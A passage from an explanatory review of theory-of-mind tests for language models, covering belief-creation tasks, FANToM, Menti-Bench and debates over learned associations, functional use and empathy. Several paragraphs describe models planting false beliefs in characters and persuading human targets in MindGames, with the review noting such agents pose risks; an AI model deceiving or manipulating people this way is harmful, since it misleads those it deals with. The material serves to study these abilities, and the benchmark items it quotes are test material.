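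| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10% | under 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7% | 0% |

The models' ranking depends on whether they are judged by their answers or their actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of the six at answering correctly, but GPT-5 succeeded more than twice as often as Gemini when the models had to act.

GPT-5 was also the only model that outperformed the human group, 40 people recruited online who had first passed two simple versions of the task. Each person did 15 tasks by dragging pictures on a screen. Slater and colleagues point out that more expert or better motivated people might have done better.

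GPT-5's answers barely predicted its actions. It failed the questions in 102 tasks, failed to create the beliefs in 90, and failed at both in 28. About 21 tasks would have both failures if the two were unrelated. The overlap would probably be larger if GPT-5 used the same model of the characters' minds to answer and to act, although a story can be confusing for reasons that don't arise when GPT-5 chooses its own moves.

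The study is relevant to the causal standard as well as to useful behaviour. A player who can reliably produce a chosen belief must in some way use the fact that people believe what they have seen. This is only part of a theory of mind, because the characters have no desires and go wherever they are sent, so the model never has to consider how desires lead to actions. Slater and colleagues say that their results don't show how well models would do with desires or intentions.

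### Following a conversation and predicting the next move

FANToM, a 2023 benchmark by Kim and colleagues, is mainly a test of robustness. In its conversations, people leave and return, so they miss some of what the others say. The observer then answers several kinds of question about the same missed fact, such as what a certain person believes about it and who could answer a question on it. On the strictest measure, the observer passes only by answering all of them correctly.

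GPT-4, the best model in 2023, passed 12.3 per cent of the time. In an informal rerun in 2026 on a fifth of the benchmark, GPT-5.5 passed 67.4 per cent of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro passed more than 60 per cent. People scored 87.5 per cent in the original study. The rerun used a different grading method, so the scores are not strictly comparable.

The newer models were much better at saying what one person believed than at listing everyone who knew a fact. People did about equally well on every kind of question, which suggests they relied on a single understanding of the conversation. However, some of the models' answers that the benchmark marked wrong were reasonable. In one conversation, Collin explains a family tradition to Elena, who then leaves. Nina arrives, and Collin greets her as Elena. A model answered that Collin thinks Nina knows about the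 tradition, since he seems to have mistaken her for Elena.

*Mental World Modeling* (Fei and Zhao, July 2026) introduced Menti-Bench, a set of 448 short scenes in text, pictures or video. For each scene, the observer chooses which of six actions a character will most likely take next. In one, Alice secretly wants to delay Bob in finding a folder, and the correct answer is that she puts on an act and sends him to look somewhere else. Scores are roughly the percentage of correct answers, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest of eight models.

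| How GPT-5.6 Sol chose | Score |
|---|---|
| From the six options alone, without the scene | 33.2 |
| Directly | 69.6 |
| After reasoning in writing | 79.2 |
| By majority vote among six separate pieces of reasoning | 83.6 |
| With Fei and Zhao's own method | 90.7 |
| With that method and the correct intermediate steps supplied | 97.0 |
| People, for comparison | 98.5 |

The benchmark measures whether the observer predicts behaviour correctly. In Alice's case, the scene already includes what she wants, so the observer has to predict her action from a known intention and doesn't have to infer that intention from her behaviour.

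Fei and Zhao's method makes the model describe the physical scene and the characters' mental states, work out what the chosen character can perceive, and simulate the result of each option before picking one. They conclude that modelling mental states explicitly is necessary for predicting human decisions. "Necessary" is too strong, since GPT-5.6 Sol still scored 80.1 when they removed the mental-state information from the method. Across the eight models, removing the physical information lowered scores by 16.5 points, while removing the mental-state information lowered them by 12.1. The method also makes many separate predictions in sequence, so some of its advantage over six pieces of ordinary reasoning may come from doing more work.

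### Could learned associations be enough?

On the *deflationary reading*, a language model could produce these results without any account of how beliefs and desires lead to actions. It was trained on many stories in which people look for things in the wrong place, and it may continue a new story the way such stories usually go.

GPT-4o's results in MovieWorld fit this reading, as does a result from the Inspection Game. Gemini 2.0 Flash earned 58 per cent more in that game when it had to predict its opponent's move before choosing its own. Its predictions were wrong more often than right, so the gain cannot have come from understanding its opponent better. The MindGames experiments with human targets showed that a model can also persuade people while learning almost nothing about them.

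GPT-5's success rate varied more across the five settings than people's did, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points compared with about 1. Slater and colleagues suggest that models may rely more heavily than people on associations between words. But each setting had only 120 tasks, and chance alone could produce a standard deviation of nearly 4 points for a player that succeeds 80 per cent of the time. People's unusually even results may also be partly due to chance.

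A defender of the models can reply that "learned associations" describes where an ability came from, not how it works. People also learn much of what they know about minds from experience, and a network trained to predict text might develop an internal model of beliefs and desires if that improved its predictions. The learned-associations explanation is useful only if it predicts where a model will fail. Muchovej and colleagues' version does this by predicting that a model will give different answers to equivalent problems.

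GPT-5's success at creating beliefs is harder to attribute to familiar stories, because it had to plan a sequence of moves that satisfied up to three goals at once. But the rules of that environment are simple, and a player who knew only that people believe what they last saw could solve many of the tasks. Slater and colleagues acknowledge that shortcuts could explain their results.

Another reply is that people use shortcuts too, so if using a shortcut ruled out social cognition, it would often rule it out in people. In the maze experiments of 2009, a crude rule matched people's ratings almost as well as inverse planning did. In Rock, Paper, Scissors, the human players did not adapt to their most sophisticated opponent. In MindGames, people did worse than o1-preview when both were shown the target's mental states.

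This reply shows that using a shortcut does not settle the question, but it does not show that models and people are alike. The better test is what an observer can do when the shortcut stops working. People could still tell the goals apart in the mazes where the crude rule failed, while GPT-4o often failed to carry its answers over from fruit to films. A person who plays badly with three seconds to choose might also do much better with more time.

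### Is reliable use what matters?

On the *functional reading*, how a system works inside matters less than whether it reliably uses information about other minds to predict what they will do or to achieve a goal. One reason to take this view is that an AI agent that can make someone believe a falsehood is a risk whether or not it has a theory of mind. Another is that researchers cannot examine the internal workings of most commercial models, so they must rely on behaviour.

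Slater and colleagues roughly share this view. They think today's models would probably manage the belief-changing part of a real task, and that failures are more likely to come from the task's other demands. Fei and Zhao also make only a functional claim. They write that none of their results is evidence that a language model has a theory of mind or understands people as humans do.

Muchovej and colleagues reply that a causal model matters because we could be more confident that an AI system with one would make sensible judgements in unfamiliar situations. A high success rate in five simulated places with obedient characters doesn't give the same confidence, because real people may refuse to leave the room, wonder why someone asked them to, or work out for themselves that the coffee machine has moved.

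Supporters of the two readings can therefore accept the same results so far but expect different ones in future. If GPT-5 succeeds because it has an abstract account of how people form beliefs, it should also succeed in unfamiliar situations, but if it relies on many separate associations, it should fail in some of them, and it will be hard to predict which.

The functional case is also stronger for beliefs than for desires. FANToM and the coffee-machine task concern what people know or believe, and in Rock, Paper, Scissors everyone has the same aim. Some scenes in Menti-Bench may require the observer to infer what a character wants, but the score depends only on choosing the right action. None of these tests directly measures the ability to infer what people want from what they do, which is the inference GPT-4o did worst at.

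### Consciousness and empathy

Success at any of these tasks would not show that a system is conscious, meaning that it has experiences of its own. The inverse-planning program in the food-truck study infers what a student wants for lunch, but few people would think it feels anything. Conversely, a newborn baby may feel pain long before it understands that other people have beliefs. Fei and Zhao say that their method tracks mental states from the outside and does not simulate anyone's private experience.

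Empathy is easier to confuse with theory of mind, because the word can mean recognising what someone feels, feeling something similar, or caring enough to help. *ZenGen* (2026), which classifies social abilities for testing language models, lists empathy alongside belief, desire and intention as a part of *mentalizing*, which means recognising and inferring mental states. By contrast, *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* mentions the common criticism that AI systems lack affective and motivational empathy, which involve sharing feelings and being moved to act on them.

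Recognising a feeling doesn't require sharing it or caring about it. A successful swindler, for example, may read people very well. In the coffee-machine task, a model received the same credit for leaving a character deceived as for leaving one well informed, so its score doesn't measure whether it cares.

People often attribute mental states to AI tools based on their own expectations and the tool's behaviour, and those who do so tend to trust the tool more and feel closer to it. Users may therefore believe that an assistant shares their grief because it describes that grief accurately.
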